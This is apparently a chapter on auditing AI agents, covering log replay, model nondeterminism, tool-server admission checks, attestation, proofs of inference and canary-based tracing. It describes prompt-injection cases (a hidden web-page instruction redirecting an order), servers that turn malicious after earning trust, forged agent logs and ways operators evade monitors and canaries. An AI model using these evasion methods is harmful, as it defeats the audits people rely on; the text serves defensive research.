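Even if the translation service publishes receipts and keeps a witnessed log, somebody still has to check those records for violations. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) automated this for ordinary distributed systems through *replay*, which feeds a computer's recorded inputs into a correct copy of its software and compares the results with the recorded outputs. Replay relies on software that always gives the same output for the same input. AI agents rarely do this, but parts of the method still work for them.

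### How PeerReview works

Each computer in PeerReview is a *node* with its own signing key, and several other nodes, called its *witnesses*, audit it. A transparency log's witnesses check only that the log's history is consistent, but PeerReview's witnesses also re-run the node's work.

1. Every node keeps a hash chain of all the messages it sends and receives.
2. When a node sends a message, it attaches an *authenticator*, a signed statement of the entry's number and the latest hash. This commits the node to everything in its log up to that point.
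3. The recipient logs the message and returns an acknowledgement with an authenticator of its own. If no acknowledgement comes, the sender can complain to the recipient's witnesses.
4. Nodes forward the authenticators they receive to the signer's witnesses. A witness then demands all the log entries between the earliest and the latest authenticator. The entries must form one chain that contains every hash the node has signed.
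5. The witness starts a *reference implementation*, a trusted copy of the node's software, from a recent snapshot. It feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs with the log.
6. Other nodes fetch the evidence from the witnesses and check it for themselves.

### Two grants that cannot both be right

Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate this with a server that has 10 units of storage to lend. A client asks for *k* units. If at least *k* are free, the server grants them, and otherwise it keeps the request waiting until another client releases some.

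Suppose one client asks for 8 units and receives them. While it still holds them, another client asks for 5 and receives those too. Each client sees a correct answer to its own request, but the server has lent 13 units out of 10. Both clients forward the server's authenticators, and a witness asks for the log. The server has three options:

| What the server hands over | What the witness finds | Verdict |
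|---|---|---|
| One log with both grants | After the grant of 8, the reference implementation has 2 units left and keeps the request for 5 waiting, but the log contains a grant | Exposed |
| A log with only one of the grants | The signed hash for the other grant does not fit the chain | Exposed |
| Nothing | No answer to a valid demand | Suspected |

The server can't make the totals add up by inventing a release of the 8 units, because a log entry for an incoming message needs the sender's authenticator.

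### Exposed and suspected nodes

A node is *exposed* when another node holds proof of its misbehaviour, which anyone can check and which stays valid forever. A node is *suspected* when it has not answered a demand or acknowledged a message. It may be hiding something, or its network connection may be down, so the suspicion ends as soon as it responds. Until then, correct nodes can refuse to deal with it.

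PeerReview guarantees completeness and accuracy. *Completeness* means that every correct node eventually and permanently suspects any node that never acknowledges a correct node's message. It also means that if a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node eventually exposes or permanently suspects either that node or an accomplice that passed on the effects. *Accuracy* means that no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it permanently.

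Completeness requires that each node or at least one of its witnesses be honest. If a node and all its witnesses are dishonest, some breaches may go undetected, but an innocent party can still always clear itself, as accountability requires.

### What auditing cost

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a network file system, a peer-to-peer email service and a system in which viewers pass a video stream to one another. In the email test, three nodes falsely denied holding a stored item, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply.

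On the file server, the time for an empty request rose from 78 to 1,624 microseconds, mostly because of the signatures. With two witnesses per server, each server handled about a third as many requests, since it also had to re-run the work of two other servers. In the email service, five witnesses per node raised average traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

Traffic limits the system's size. To guarantee detection when a fraction *φ* of *N* nodes may be faulty, each node needs about *φN* witnesses, and its traffic grows with the square of *N*. If users accept a small probability *P* that some node has only faulty witnesses, the number of witnesses falls to

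*ψ* = ln(1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*N*)) / ln *φ*, rounded up.

With a tenth of the nodes faulty and *P* set to one in a million, this gives:

| Nodes | Witnesses per node, guaranteed detection | Witnesses per node, probabilistic detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

If nodes also forward only a random sample of authenticators, traffic grows with the logarithm of *N*. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email service could then grow from about 130 nodes to more than 10,000 on the home broadband of the time.

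### Why a model's output changes between runs

PeerReview assumes deterministic software. Its designers removed ordinary sources of randomness by recording clock times and random number generator seeds. They also changed 467 lines of the Linux kernel because the file system assigned storage locations at random.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible token, and the software usually draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tests agents at a temperature of 1.0, the default for most providers. Recording the seed makes the draw repeatable. At a temperature of 0 there is no draw, because the software always takes the most likely token.

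The text can still change at temperature 0, because computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. The order of additions in a model depends on how busy the server is, because the server processes several customers' requests as a batch and splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for that batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the software computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*) for a single request but adds the same four numbers from left to right in a batch of four. Even a difference in the last digits can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and every later token builds on that choice. The wording of the company's translation can therefore depend on what other customers were requesting at that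 moment, which is not in the company's log or its receipt.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which describes a test of this effect. The company asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". With software that keeps the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

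Batching is only one cause. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time and studied the effect of *prompt caching*, in which a server reuses stored results for the beginning of a prompt. Caching changes how many tokens the model processes at once, which changes the arithmetic. An outside auditor usually cannot control for this, because commercial services hide the state of their caches (*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). Hardware also matters. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the type and number of processors and the batch size shifted one small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9 percent and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, even without random sampling.

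### The price of repeatable answers

An operator that runs its own model can now make the model's outputs repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a mode that does this for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Repeatability slows the model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch slowed by 56 percent, so one customer who wanted an auditable translation would have delayed the other ten.

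Zhao and colleagues reduce the slowdown by processing each prompt alone and then filling every batch up to the same size with dummy entries. The batch never changes shape, so the fast software can stay. For a batch of 32 requests, one step of text generation took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 88.4 for the older method and 19.4 with no guarantee of repeatability. The guarantee holds only for the same model, hardware, software versions and number format, so an auditor a year later needs a copy of the whole installation. Even then, repeatability needs testing. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that handling several requests at once prevented exact repetition even in modes designed to ensure it, so they replay one request at a time on an otherwise idle server.

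When only the vendor can run a model, an auditor has to accept similar answers rather than identical ones. Zhou sent 100 prompts to each of nine models, ten times each at temperature 0, and scored the similarity of the answers, with 1 meaning identical. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 against itself, while Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.169. Answers from different models averaged 0.114. Zhou's best cut-off for telling one model from another was 0.146, so many genuine repeats from Kimi would probably fail the check.

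Nondeterminism in agents undermines PeerReview's accuracy guarantee. If a deterministic program's replay differs from its log, the node is at fault, but an agent's replay may differ only because the server was busier during one of the runs. A mismatch can then justify suspicion but not exposure. The agent's operator may also have no way to clear itself, whereas a node suspected of failing to answer can do so by answering.

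Zhou also proves that the problem spreads along a chain of agents. If an auditor cannot replay the sub-agent that placed the order, a perfect replay of the translation agent shows only that that agent processed the order it received. The auditor cannot connect the result to the company's original instruction.

### An instruction is not a reference implementation

Even if exact replay took no effort, the auditor would still need a program that defines correct behaviour. In the longer report on PeerReview, Haeberlen and colleagues call a node's actions valid if its software could have produced them from the inputs it received. This test rules out the second grant by a storage server, but it rules out very little for a language model that draws tokens at random, because almost any text has some chance of appearing.

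If the auditor uses the agent's own model, settings and seed as the reference, an agent that was misled can still pass the audit. In the earlier example, a hidden line on a web page makes the purchasing agent order a German translation, although the employee asked for English. Given the same instruction and page, the model orders German again, so the outputs match. The replay confirms what this model does with this text, but no available program computes what the employee wanted. A better model would not work as the reference either, because two good agents may choose different services or word an order differently without either being at fault. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that investigate transactions. Two runs can reach the same decision through different tool calls, and the difference may be harmless or may mean that the agent consulted other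 information.

Haeberlen and colleagues anticipated this limit when they distinguished the letter of a protocol from its spirit. In a shared storage system that lets users declare how much space they contribute, a user who declares zero defeats the purpose but breaks no rule, so PeerReview cannot expose that user unless the protocol requires a minimum. They also note that a faulty weather station may report a breeze as a gale, and that replay cannot detect a false input. The hostile page is this kind of input to the purchasing agent.

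"Act helpfully on this instruction" states an intent but no exact requirements. The company can turn part of that intent into rules, for example by requiring the service to log a first draft and a revised text as separate entries. An auditor could then expose a service that logged no revision. But a service that only moved two commas and logged the result as a revision would still comply with the rule.

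Du and Chen use such rules instead of a reference implementation. Each agent has registered duties that an auditor can check from its signed messages, such as combining other agents' answers by a stated method. When something goes wrong, the auditor re-runs the events without a suspect message to see whether the harm would still have occurred. An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and the breach made a difference to the outcome. In tests with teams of agents solving school mathematics problems, the system's error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, against 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. The comparison favours Du and Chen somewhat, because they measured error against their own definition of responsibility.

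They also prove that if agents can make honest mistakes while following every duty, no rule based only on the record can both clear all dutiful agents and catch every wrong output that caused harm. Findings of culpability also depend heavily on which duties are chosen. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, 69.8 percent of the findings changed.

### Who would do the auditing

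PeerReview also assumes strong identities, because exposure does little harm to a node that can return under a new name. The identity that matters is the operator's, so a company's long-term signing key is enough, but an API key or a short-lived sub-agent's key is not.

An honest auditor may be harder to find. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that clients could act as witnesses for the servers they depend on. For the translation service, this would mean showing one customer's contracts to another, since replay needs the full inputs, not just hashes. Recordings of agents are especially revealing. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for replaying agents in software tests, warns that these recordings copy prompts and tool inputs and may contain secrets. The tool removes sensitive values before saving, which suits tests, but an auditor cannot replay the translation of a contract whose terms are missing.

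Auditors would also have to pay for the computing, since two witnesses who each re-run every translation triple the model's work. *LogAct* (2026) rejects the related idea of running several copies of an agent and comparing them, because of the cost and because nobody can say how many copies might misbehave. Instead, it has trusted checkers examine a shared log.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit an agent without re-running it. One model condenses each run into a plain account of actions and outcomes, and another checks the account against any policy, including one written later. In tests on 900 recorded runs, using policies that combined several facts, a small model reading the accounts rated a violating run as more suspect than a compliant one about 78 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a larger model reading the full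 records. This is useful for choosing which runs a person should examine, but far too unreliable to expose anyone as a violator.

### Replaying everything except the model

PeerReview lets developers leave parts of a program outside the audit and treat their output as logged inputs. An operator can treat the language model in the same way. The log stores each of the model's answers, and the auditor supplies them to the operator's software instead of calling the model again.

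Several recent systems support this kind of replay. *NovaFabric* (2026) can re-run an agent's program with the recorded answers from its model and MCP tools, but it does not guarantee that remote models will give the same answers again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system with a strict mode that stops when the replay departs from the log and reports which event was responsible. Code that reads the current time, for instance, fails in strict mode.

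This makes the company's spending check auditable. Suppose the log shows that the check approved the model's request to spend 500 euros when the limit was 200. The auditor runs the same check on the same request, gets a refusal, and can expose the operator. The same method works for the checks that a merchant must make on an AP2 mandate and for a proxy's decision to allow a call, as long as the rules are fixed code and the log includes everything they depend on, such as earlier spending. Recording such checks need not slow an agent much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records.

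A dishonest operator could replace the model's request for 500 euros with one for 150 before logging it, and the replay would succeed. The auditor therefore needs another record of what the model wrote.

### Contradictions and silence

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) build on PeerReview's idea that each party keeps its own record. They examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them. In 28 runs, they made one framework omit the model's statements from its record or invent new ones, and the record passed the framework's own hash-chain check every time.

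Their remedy is to keep a second log, outside the agent's software, that records the agent's traffic with the model and the processes it starts. Anything that appears in only one of the two logs is suspicious. Comparing the two under rules fixed in advance caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, though nobody had tampered with them.

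An attacker who knew the comparison's rules got all 35 forgeries past it by repeating genuine sentences, until Dai and colleagues tightened the rules. The comparison also works only if whoever keeps the second log is honest. The model vendor could keep that log, since its stored copies of all 708 model calls in the test matched the second log exactly. In the translation case, the vendor's copy would show that the model had asked for 500 euros.

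Some contradictions can be proved without replay or a second log. Suppose the translation service has ten hours of a human reviser's time to sell on a particular day, and signs a confirmation for eight hours to one customer and five to another. Like the two grants of storage, each confirmation looks plausible alone, but together they prove the service oversold. The proof holds whether or not a language model wrote the confirmations. To detect the overselling, though, the customers must compare their confirmations or send them to a common witness.

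Suspicion also works for agents, because it requires only that a party answer. If the company ignores a delivered translation, the service can send the message to the company's witnesses, who pass it on. The company must then either acknowledge it, which gives the service evidence of receipt, or remain under suspicion. A suspected company may already have read the text without giving a receipt, so this is consistent with the proof that fair exchange needs a trusted third party.

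The video test showed how this pressure can work. A viewer that passed on the stream only when witnesses demanded it still received most of the video, but had to send more data than if it had cooperated. A viewer that refused lost the stream because the other nodes stopped sending to it. PeerReview's nodes cut off a suspect automatically, but translation services would first have to agree to share their suspicions and turn away a paying customer.

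## How a caller can check the work a service did

A signed receipt shows what text the translation service delivered, but not whether the service revised the text or translated it well. To find out, the company has to establish that its agent reached the approved service, that this service ran the promised software or model, and that the translation is correct. None of these guarantees the next, because an approved service can run a cheaper model than it advertises, and the advertised model can still translate badly.

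### Admitting a server before the first call

A server's web certificate shows only that the connection reached the named address, so a fraudulent service with a similar name and its own valid certificate would also pass this check. The way people install services makes such mix-ups likely. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73 percent told readers to run code straight from GitHub without checking its integrity.

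Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a check that comes before any tool call. The service publishes a short signed document at a fixed address on its website. The document gives the service's identity, publisher and version, the most sensitive class of data it may handle, and the key that signed the document. It can also list the hosts for which it is valid. The company's software keeps its own list of trusted signers and checks that:

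1. the document describes an MCP server;
2. it has a signature and names the signing key;
3. the key is on the company's list and has not expired;
4. the company lets this signer vouch for data this sensitive;
5. the signature matches the document;
6. the service may handle data as sensitive as the contract;
7. the connection goes to one of the listed hosts.

In strict mode, the software refuses the connection at the first failure. Even after the software admits a server, the agent can use only the tools on a list the company wrote. If a hostile web page leads the agent to call a tool that deletes the archive, the software stops the call before it reaches the network.

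In one test, a language model invented 27,025 tool names to get past the list and forged 14,378 documents. The software rejected them all, as expected, because it accepts only exact names and valid signatures. A smaller set of attacks was more useful because it exposed a missing check on the host, which Metere then added.

The document contains a version number but no hash of the software, so a service can change its program and keep the same document. The document also has no expiry date of its own. Public servers do not yet publish such documents, so Metere's software relies on a locally signed file for Google's Gmail server.

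Maloyan and Namiot propose using certificates that expire, authenticating every message, and restricting the flow of data between servers. In their tests with 2024 models, these measures cut the share of successful attacks from 52.8 to 12.4 percent and added a median of at most 8.3 milliseconds per message. However, the messages are authenticated with MACs, which anyone holding the shared key can produce, so they would not prove to a judge who sent them.

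### Servers that turn after earning trust

Checks at admission cannot reveal what a server will do later. In 2025, a package called postmark-mcp worked properly through fifteen versions before an update began sending users' messages to an unauthorised address. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with a server that returns correct results for a set number of calls and then starts to falsify or withhold them. The test has 360 tasks, ten for each combination of nine attacks and four fields, such as finance and navigation. An attack succeeds if the agent adopts the server's false result in its final answer.

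The test covered six models, with and without SHIELD, a monitor that learns from the honest phase what normal replies look like. SHIELD then checks replies for missing fields and unusual values, and can use a language model to judge whether a reply is plausible.

| What the server does after it turns | Attacks that succeed | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Returns real data about the wrong thing | 90.6% | 74.0% |
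| Reverses a result, such as "pass" to "fail" | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Distorts the data a little more with each call | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| All nine attacks | 69.5% | 42.7% |

Without the SHIELD monitor, attacks succeeded 60.2 percent of the time against GPT-5, the most resistant model. Newer models may do better, but when a server returns genuine data about the wrong company, nothing in the reply reveals the substitution. The overall rates also include an attack in which the server returns nothing. This attack succeeded almost every time, with or without SHIELD, because no monitor can restore missing data. SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7 percent of honest replies.

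Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that the server's honest phase makes the agent less wary. They did not vary when the server turns dishonest, leaving that to a later experiment, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from earned trust and how much from agents believing whatever a tool returns.

A caller can also test a server before relying on it. MCPShield, a system by Zhou and colleagues, sends made-up requests before the first real one, runs the tools in isolation on the caller's own machine and periodically reviews their past behaviour. This raised the share of attacks that agents withstood from about 10 to 95 percent. Against servers that turned malicious later, the share rose from zero to between 79 and 98 percent, depending on the model. But each trial request carries a flag marking it as a mock call, so a hostile server could look for the flag and behave well only when it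 is present.

### Attesting to the software

The company may have the right service and still not get what it paid for. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a model provider can save money unnoticed. The provider can use a smaller model, store the model's numbers less precisely, skip some of its layers, drop part of a long text, reduce the time spent reasoning, or return an answer stored from a similar earlier request.

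*Remote attestation* provides hardware-backed evidence of which software a service is running. As the machine starts, each stage of software hashes the next before running it, and a protected chip stores the hashes. The company sends a nonce, and the chip signs a statement containing the nonce and the hashes, using a key that the chip's maker has certified. Because the nonce is new each time, the service cannot reuse an old statement. The company compares the hashes with those of the approved software. To link the statement to one translation, the approved software can create a signing key pair, have the chip include the public key in its statement, and sign the translation with the private key.

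The protection slows processing only a little. Song cites measurements on an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, in which protected mode reduced throughput by 15.4 percent with one request at a time and by 2.9 percent with 64 at once. The caller has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's physical security. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because the service, or a firm it pays, physically controls the machine.

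A matching hash is also only as useful as the caller's knowledge of the hashed program, so someone the company trusts has to read the program and confirm that it includes a second revision.

### Proving a model's computation

A *proof of inference* does not depend on the chip. The service first publishes a commitment *C* to the model's weights *W*, the numbers that the model learned in training. Like a hash, the commitment fixes the weights without listing them. For a prompt *x* and a random seed *r*, the service returns a reply *y* and a proof that

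*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *F* is the model's computation. Anyone who has *C*, *x*, *r*, *y* and the proof can check this without having the weights. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, it also reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement.

Two systems from November 2026 applied such proofs to fairly large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which is meant to let users detect when a routing service or an attacker has swapped the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for models with public weights.

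| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 32 billion parameters | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion |
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 |
| Time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Size of the proof | 106 to 477 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
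| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What it checks | The whole reply, including random choices | One token by default |

The overhead figure for FlashProve comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The two ratios use different baselines, so they are not strictly comparable.

The price of a proof is no longer prohibitive for valuable work. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 US cents, and checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. A 16,384-token sequence took 398 seconds to prove, which would cost about 28 cents at the same rate. That is negligible for a 200-euro translation, but not for a request that costs a fraction of a cent.

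The harder condition is that the service must run the exact function the proof describes. Because an ordinary model's results can vary between runs, Sable replaces it with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, this version's most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7 percent of positions. It scored 81.8 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2 percent for the original. The 32-billion-parameter model is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a customer who wants a proof might have to accept a weaker model.

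A valid proof doesn't show that the committed model is good. Song cites an attack in which a provider commits to a nominally huge model whose weights are mostly empty, so running it takes hardly any computing. If the weights are public, the caller can prevent this by computing the commitment from the published model. Otherwise, the caller has to rely on whoever vouches for the commitment.

The service here is also an agent, not a single run of a model. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider can invent tool results, which steer the model's next steps. Suppose the translation agent claims to have looked up a legal term in an official glossary. A proof of inference would confirm that the model produced this translation from the text it received, even if that text included a made-up glossary entry.

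### Proving only a sample

Checking part of a computation takes much less time than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the service commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals only a few of them with their Merkle proofs. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an earlier system took 388 seconds to prove a full run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Sampling is good at catching a service that swaps the whole model, since nearly every value would be wrong, but it can easily miss a small change.

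Song acknowledges that, at the default setting, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315. In exchange for this tolerance, the method lets the provider use its ordinary, slightly unpredictable arithmetic and keep its weights secret. Producing a proof for a very small model still took about 103 times as long as producing the reply, so Song suggests proving only about 1 percent of replies. The provider would have to commit to every reply before learning which ones the auditor had picked.

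### Letting a referee find the first wrong step

*Refereed re-execution* does most of its work only after someone objects. A second party runs the same job as the service. If the results differ, the referee finds the first step on which the two parties disagree:

1. Each party commits to a hash of its state after every step.
2. The referee compares the two hashes at the halfway point.
3. If they match, the first disagreement comes later. If not, it comes at or before that point.
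4. The referee halves the remaining range again and again until one step is left.
5. The referee carries out this step itself, and the party with the wrong result loses.

A referee needs only 18 comparisons to check a computation of 262,144 steps, so it can be a small computer. In PeerReview, by contrast, a witness has to replay a node's whole log.

At least one of the parties must be honest, and honest machines must produce identical results. Verde, one such system, uses a special software library to make the results identical. According to Song, the library slows a model on a single GPU by 58 to 98 percent, and this slowdown affects every job the service runs, disputed or not.

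Other systems have a committee repeat the disputed job. In *EigenAI* (2026), committee members rerun it on attested machines. If at least two thirds of them get exactly the same reply as the provider, the provider's reply stands. Otherwise, the provider loses its deposit. *VeriLLM* (2025) lets a provider that loses the vote appeal to a larger committee, and if the appeal succeeds, it penalises the members of the first committee who voted against the provider. These methods require other people to have the model, which a vendor that keeps its weights secret will rarely allow.

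| | Attestation | Proof of inference | Refereed re-execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker needs | The approved software's hashes | The commitment, prompt, seed and reply | The model, the order and both parties' hashes |
| Result | A signed statement of what is running | A proof that anyone can check | A ruling on one step |
| What the caller must trust | The chip's maker and its physical security | The cryptography and the source of the commitment | At least one honest party and the referee |
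| Measured cost | 2.9 to 15.4% of throughput | 41 to 95 times the ordinary computing time | 58 to 98% slower |

### Catching swapped models and padded bills from outside

If the provider offers none of these, a customer can still look for signs of a cheaper model in the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) sends 200 requests and measures how likely the claimed model would have been to write each reply. A reply that is improbable at every plausible setting suggests that the provider used a different model. One audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU.

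The audit's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent across 26 honest services that offered one of two open models. When a provider swapped the model in only a tenth of its replies, the audit detected the swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Older tests could not detect this with the same number of requests.

The method needs a local copy of the claimed model. *KBF* (2026) avoids this by using the limits of what a model knows as a fingerprint, and tested the approach on 16 commercial services. The auditor takes the reference fingerprint from a provider it believes to be honest, so if that provider has also swapped the model, the reference fingerprint will be of the wrong model.

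Audits of this kind find patterns across many replies. A bank could use one to learn that its supplier often uses a cheaper model, but not to identify who or what translated a particular contract.

Padded bills are harder to detect. Many model vendors charge by the token, and a customer can recount the tokens in the visible reply if the vendor has published its rules for splitting text. But customers also pay for reasoning that vendors often keep hidden, and they cannot tell from the visible text whether a model used 2,000 hidden tokens or 20,000. Song would require the provider to prove its usage counts too. Until vendors offer such proofs, a fixed price is the simplest protection. The company pays 200 euros however many tokens its translation takes, so the translation service bears the risk that its model vendor overcharges.

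### Answers that are easy or hard to check

Sometimes the company can check the answer directly, without knowing how the service produced it. It can add up a column of figures again, look up a booking reference with the airline, or run a program's tests. The company has to do this itself or through someone independent of the service, because a service that invents a booking can also invent a confirmation. Tests can still miss errors, because they cover only the cases their author thought of.

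A translation has no such test, and repeating the whole job would defeat the purpose of ordering it, so callers usually check a sample. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) illustrates the limit of sampling with a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The claim is false if one speaker has a talk from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. Checking many pairs of sessions without finding a conflict doesn't prove the claim, because an unchecked pair could still conflict.

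The same is true of the contract. Suppose it has 100 clauses and the service mistranslated five. If a lawyer checks ten clauses at random, the chance that all ten are correct is

(95/100) × (94/99) × … × (86/91) ≈ 58 percent.

The lawyer must check 45 clauses to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. If only one clause is wrong, the lawyer must check 95 clauses. The company should therefore start with the clauses on price, liability and termination, where a mistake would cost most, and add a random selection of other clauses that the service cannot predict.

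A caller can get a second translation from another service and check the passages where the two differ in meaning, since at least one version is probably wrong there. Agreement is weaker evidence that a passage is right, particularly if both services use the same model and share its weaknesses. A language model can also compare the translation with the original at little cost, but it may miss the same legal nuance the translator did.

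Customers can share what they learn through a reputation system. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shared ledger can keep reputation records and enforce penalties but cannot judge whether an agent's reasoning is correct. The system is therefore only as reliable as its customers' reviews, and customers cannot always judge the work. Many people who order a translation, for example, do so because they cannot read the original. Reputation also gives a service a reason to work well only while it wants more orders. A service can build an excellent reputation through honest work and then cheat the customers who trust it.

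### Proving that a text came from a website

Some answers, such as an exchange rate or a glossary entry, are copied from another source. The service could offer a record of its TLS connection to that source as evidence, but it could also forge an ordinary record of this kind.

Protocols such as TLSNotary and DECO solve this by splitting the visitor's key between the visitor and an independent verifier, who set up the connection together. The website handles this as an ordinary connection and does not have to cooperate. The visitor must commit to the encrypted reply before learning the verifier's part of the key, so it cannot substitute a different reply. It can then reveal a passage, such as the glossary entry, and keep the rest private. A judge other than the verifier has to trust that the verifier and the visitor did not collude.

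If the company's agent had used this protocol to fetch the web page with the hidden German instruction, the company could prove that the website sent that instruction. The agent would have had to use the protocol when it fetched the page, because the company cannot make such a proof from its logs afterwards.

The proof shows where a text came from, but not whether it is true. If the translation service promises "two careful revisions" on its website, the company can prove that the service made that promise but not that it did the revisions.

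### The missing second revision

Whether the company can check for the second revision depends on who was supposed to make it. If a language model does the work, the service can prove two runs, one that produces the draft *y*₁ from the contract and another that produces the final text *y*₂ from the contract, the draft and an instruction to revise:

*y*₁ = *F*(*W*, contract, *r*₁)
*y*₂ = *F*(*W*, contract ‖ *y*₁ ‖ "revise", *r*₂)

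If the contract and each version of the translation are about 4,000 tokens long, both runs fit within the length Solberg tested. The two proofs together would cost less than 60 cents. Attesting a program that always makes both passes would cost even less and would also work with a model whose weights are secret. With either method, the service could answer the complaint that the revision never took place.

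If the company paid for a human reviser, neither method helps, because no chip or proof can show that a person read the text. The company can require the service to deliver the draft along with the final text, and ask the reviser to sign a statement with their own key. An expert could then assess the changes between the two versions.

In both cases, somebody still has to judge whether the revision was careful. A lawyer who reads 45 clauses may well charge more than the 200 euros in dispute, so for a single order the company will probably check only the few clauses that matter most. A customer with thousands of orders can check a random few thoroughly, spread the cost over all of its orders, and stop using a service that fails the checks.

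## Tracing an action when the caller was not identified

A service may know far less about a caller that harms it than a customer knows about the service. Suppose an agent contacts the translation service from a home network address and signs nothing. The documents it sends contain hidden instructions to copy passages from other customers' contracts into the reply. The service has the requests and the address, but neither shows who runs the agent.

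If the agent uses a hosted language model, the vendor's logs link its model calls to an account, but the vendor does not see the attack and cannot tell which of its many sessions it came from. Chocron and colleagues link the attack to a session with a *canary*, a recognisable signal that someone plants in text the agent will read and that the vendor then looks for in its logs.

### From a planted signal to an account

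The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as a reference code. In the translation case, the method would work like this:

1. The service puts a made-up order reference, "TR-7Q4M19", in its next reply and notes that the agent received it at 15:20.
2. An authority sends the reference to each participating vendor and asks for a search of the period from 15:18 to 15:22.
3. Each vendor searches the model inputs of every session active in those four minutes.
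4. A vendor that finds the reference can warn or suspend the account. It can also give the result to the authority, which may need a court order to learn the account holder's name.

The authority could be the police or a large platform's abuse team. The vendor has to know the request is genuine, so a small translation firm would probably need one of them to ask on its behalf. The vendor runs the search internally, and the authority sees no other customer's text. The search also takes little computation, because the work depends on how many sessions were active at the time, not on the size of the archive.

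If nobody can contact the agent directly, the authority can plant canaries where it expects the agent to go next, such as on the remaining computers in a network it is working through. If the authority guesses wrong, it gets no evidence, but it doesn't incriminate anyone either.

Chocron and colleagues count any long enough passage as a canary if it is unique within the search period. In principle, a service that already puts a unique number in every reply could therefore trace a call weeks later, if it kept the number and the time and the vendor kept its log.

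In the tests, the vendor's search found every code planted in a conversation or in a server's replies during hacking exercises, as long as the code reached the model. Codes on web pages were harder to find because agents often strip or summarise a page before the model reads it. When another language model summarised the page, the most durable visible codes survived more than 60 percent of the time.

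### Operators who try to hide

A dishonest operator can destroy a reference code by having another program rewrite everything before it reaches the vendor. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use *semantic canaries*, features of the content such as a caller's mood, the topic of a conversation or the layout of a page. Many innocent sessions involve an annoyed customer, so one feature can't identify anyone. The authority therefore picks a secret set of *k* features from a list of *n*, and the vendor reports a match if it finds at least *m* of those *k*.

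With *n* = 30, *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, an operator escapes by removing at least three of the five secret features. If it removes a fixed set of *s* features from everything its agent reads, without knowing which five matter, its chance of escaping is

*P* = Σ C(*s*, *j*) × C(30 − *s*, 5 − *j*) / C(30, 5), for *j* from 3 to 5,

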